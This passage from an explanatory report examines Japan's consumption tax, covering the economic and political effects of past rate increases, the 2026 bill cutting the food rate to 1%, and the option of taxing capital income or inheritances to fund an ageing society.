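*Population ageing and public finances* (Romero-Jordán, 2026) applies the household ages projected for 2040 to Spain's 2025 tax data. Revenue from income tax, social contributions and value-added tax falls by 3.3% in total, or €12.9 billion. Income tax is the most vulnerable. Value-added tax revenue falls because older households spend less and because a larger share of their spending goes on food, medicine and other goods with reduced rates. Japan also taxes food at a reduced rate, so a shift in spending toward food would lower its consumption tax revenue too, and a 1% rate on food would increase the loss.

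### What the increases cost the economy and the parties behind them

Households bought cars, appliances and other durable goods before each increase and cut back afterwards. Output fell at an annual rate of about 7% in the quarter after each increase, according to estimates at the time. The 2019 figure is hard to interpret because a severe typhoon hit Japan that October and the pandemic followed within months. The government had also softened that increase by keeping the tax on food at 8% and refunding part of the price of cashless purchases.

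The damage from the 2014 increase lasted longer. Wages did not keep up with the higher prices, and real household spending stayed below its 2013 level for several years. The economy still grew, though weakly, for most of that time, so the increase seems to have lowered spending without starting a long recession.

Revenue rose roughly in proportion to the tax rate, so the tax could still pay for pensions despite weak consumer spending. The national government's part of the tax brought in ¥10.8 trillion in fiscal 2013 and ¥17.4 trillion in fiscal 2015, a 61% rise after a 58% increase in its rate.

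The political damage was greater. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost its upper house majority a few months after the tax began in 1989, amid a bribery scandal, and lost heavily again in 1998, the year after the second increase. The Democratic Party split over the 2012 law and lost power that December. Shinzo Abe, the LDP prime minister who carried out both later increases, postponed the second one twice, from 2015 to 2017 and then to 2019. Aging does not make such increases easier, because retired voters pay the consumption tax but would avoid higher contributions on wages.

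### Cutting the tax on food

In the February 2026 election campaign, the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, promised to suspend the tax on food for two years to help households with inflation. They settled on 1% because a zero rate would have required large changes to shops' cash registers, according to Xinhua's *Japan's plan to cut consumption tax on food sparks controversy* (2026). The bill lowers the rate on food and non-alcoholic drinks from 8% to 1% from April 2027 to March 2029. It would be the first cut in the tax's history.

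The cut would cost around ¥5 trillion a year, News On Japan reports. That is nearly a sixth of what the tax raises. The government has ruled out covering the gap with deficit bonds but has put off choosing a replacement until the end of 2026. The tax would still raise ¥27 trillion after the cut, so taxed spending would have to grow by almost a fifth to make up the lost ¥5 trillion through growth alone. If AI added as much to spending as the OECD expects it to add to Japan's productivity, the tax would bring in only about ¥0.5 trillion to ¥2.2 trillion more after ten years.

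In the example above, the retired couple would save up to ¥4,200 a month, or 1.9% of its income, and the working household ¥4,900, or 1.3%. The cut helps poorer households more relative to their income, but it also saves money for everyone else who buys food. Supermarkets may not pass on the full cut, and the economist Hideo Kumano told Japanese media that further price rises could easily cancel out the savings.

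The same bill creates a yearly cash payment that is better aimed at people with low incomes but does little for retirees. According to Newtalk's *日本食飲品消費減稅法案在眾院通過！* (2026), recipients must have income from work above a minimum and total income below a cap, and their taxes and social insurance premiums must exceed what they receive from public pensions and similar benefits by a set amount. From April 2029, when the food rate is due to return to 8%, payments would vary with income and the number of children. Taxing food at 8% and paying poorer households cash would cost less than cutting the tax for everyone. Including pensioners in the payments would answer the main objection to funding old age from consumption.

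The government has not set the amounts or the cap. Opposition lawmaker Eri Tokunaga warned that a ¥4.5 million annual cap would exclude much of the middle class, and Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama replied that the budget process would settle it, according to 日本時事新聞's *消費税・支援金法案、参院特別委で一般質疑* (2026).

The lower house passed the bill on November 6, 2026. Former Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba walked out before the vote and said the cut would "undermine fiscal discipline," according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc pushes tax cut bill through lower house amid criticism* (2026). The coalition holds 120 of the 247 seats in the upper house, four short of a majority, 日本時事新聞 reports. In early December an upper house committee was still questioning ministers about the bill and three rival proposals, one of which would lower the consumption tax for an indefinite period. If the upper house rejects the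 bill, the coalition can still pass it with a two-thirds vote in the lower house, where it holds about three-quarters of the seats.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has said that the government will not extend the cut for economic reasons, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi says consumption tax cut will not be extended for economic reasons*. Going back to 8% would still raise the tax on food by seven points, more than any increase Japan has made before. The economist Yoshiki Shinke thinks this could cause a marked fall in consumption. A future government would have to decide in early 2029 whether to restore the 8% rate, as the cost of care keeps rising.

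### Taxing capital income and inheritances instead

Japan could also raise taxes on people who own capital. The table shows how much each tax would have to rise to bring in ¥5 trillion a year if nobody changed their behavior. The figure for investment income is an assumption, and the others are approximate.

| Tax on | Amount taxed, ¥ trillion a year | Increase needed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
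| Household and other final purchases | 330 | 1.5 |
| Pay covered by the employees' pension scheme | 230 | 2.2 |
| Dividends, interest and gains on shares | 30 | 17 |
| Estates large enough to owe inheritance tax | 22 | 23 |

Consumption is the easiest place to raise the money because there is so much of it to tax. But investment income would grow fastest if AI moved income from workers to owners. If investment income doubled to ¥60 trillion, the present tax rate of about 20% would raise another ¥6 trillion. The tax would also cover profits that owners save, which the consumption tax doesn't cover until they are spent.

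The other argument for a higher rate is fairness. Japan taxes most dividends and share gains at that flat 20%, while its top rate on wages is 55%. The average tax rate falls as income rises above about ¥100 million a year, because the richest people get more of their income from shares. A minimum tax on extremely high incomes, which began in 2025, reduces this effect only at the very top.

A higher tax rate on investment income would make saving less attractive while the government is encouraging households to buy shares through tax-free accounts. Those accounts would also shelter some of the profits from AI. Foreign investors own about a third of Japanese listed shares, and a tax on Japanese shareholders would not apply to their gains, though corporate tax does apply to the profits that companies make in Japan. Raising the rate is also politically difficult. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida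 proposed an increase in 2021 and dropped the idea within days of taking office, after share prices fell.

An inheritance tax suits an aging country better than a consumption tax in one respect, because its base grows with the number of deaths. About 1.6 million people die in Japan each year, and the number should peak around 2040, when the shortage of care workers will also be severe. People over 60 own more than 60% of household financial assets. An inheritance tax collects from retirees who died with money to spare, while the consumption tax also collects from those who spend their whole pension. An inheritance tax probably discourages work and saving less than an income tax does, since many people leave money only because they did not know how long they would live.

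Only about one estate in ten owes inheritance tax, even after Japan cut the exemption by 40% in 2015. Those estates pay about 14% on average, and covering the food tax cut's yearly cost of ¥5 trillion from them alone would mean raising that rate to about 36%. Lowering the exemption again would spread the tax across more estates, including those of more families whose main asset is a house. Rich families can reduce the tax by giving money away early or moving abroad, and heirs to a small business may have to sell part of it to pay. Raising an extra ¥1 trillion or ¥2 trillion a year is more realistic and would cover up to two-fifths of the cost of the food tax cut.
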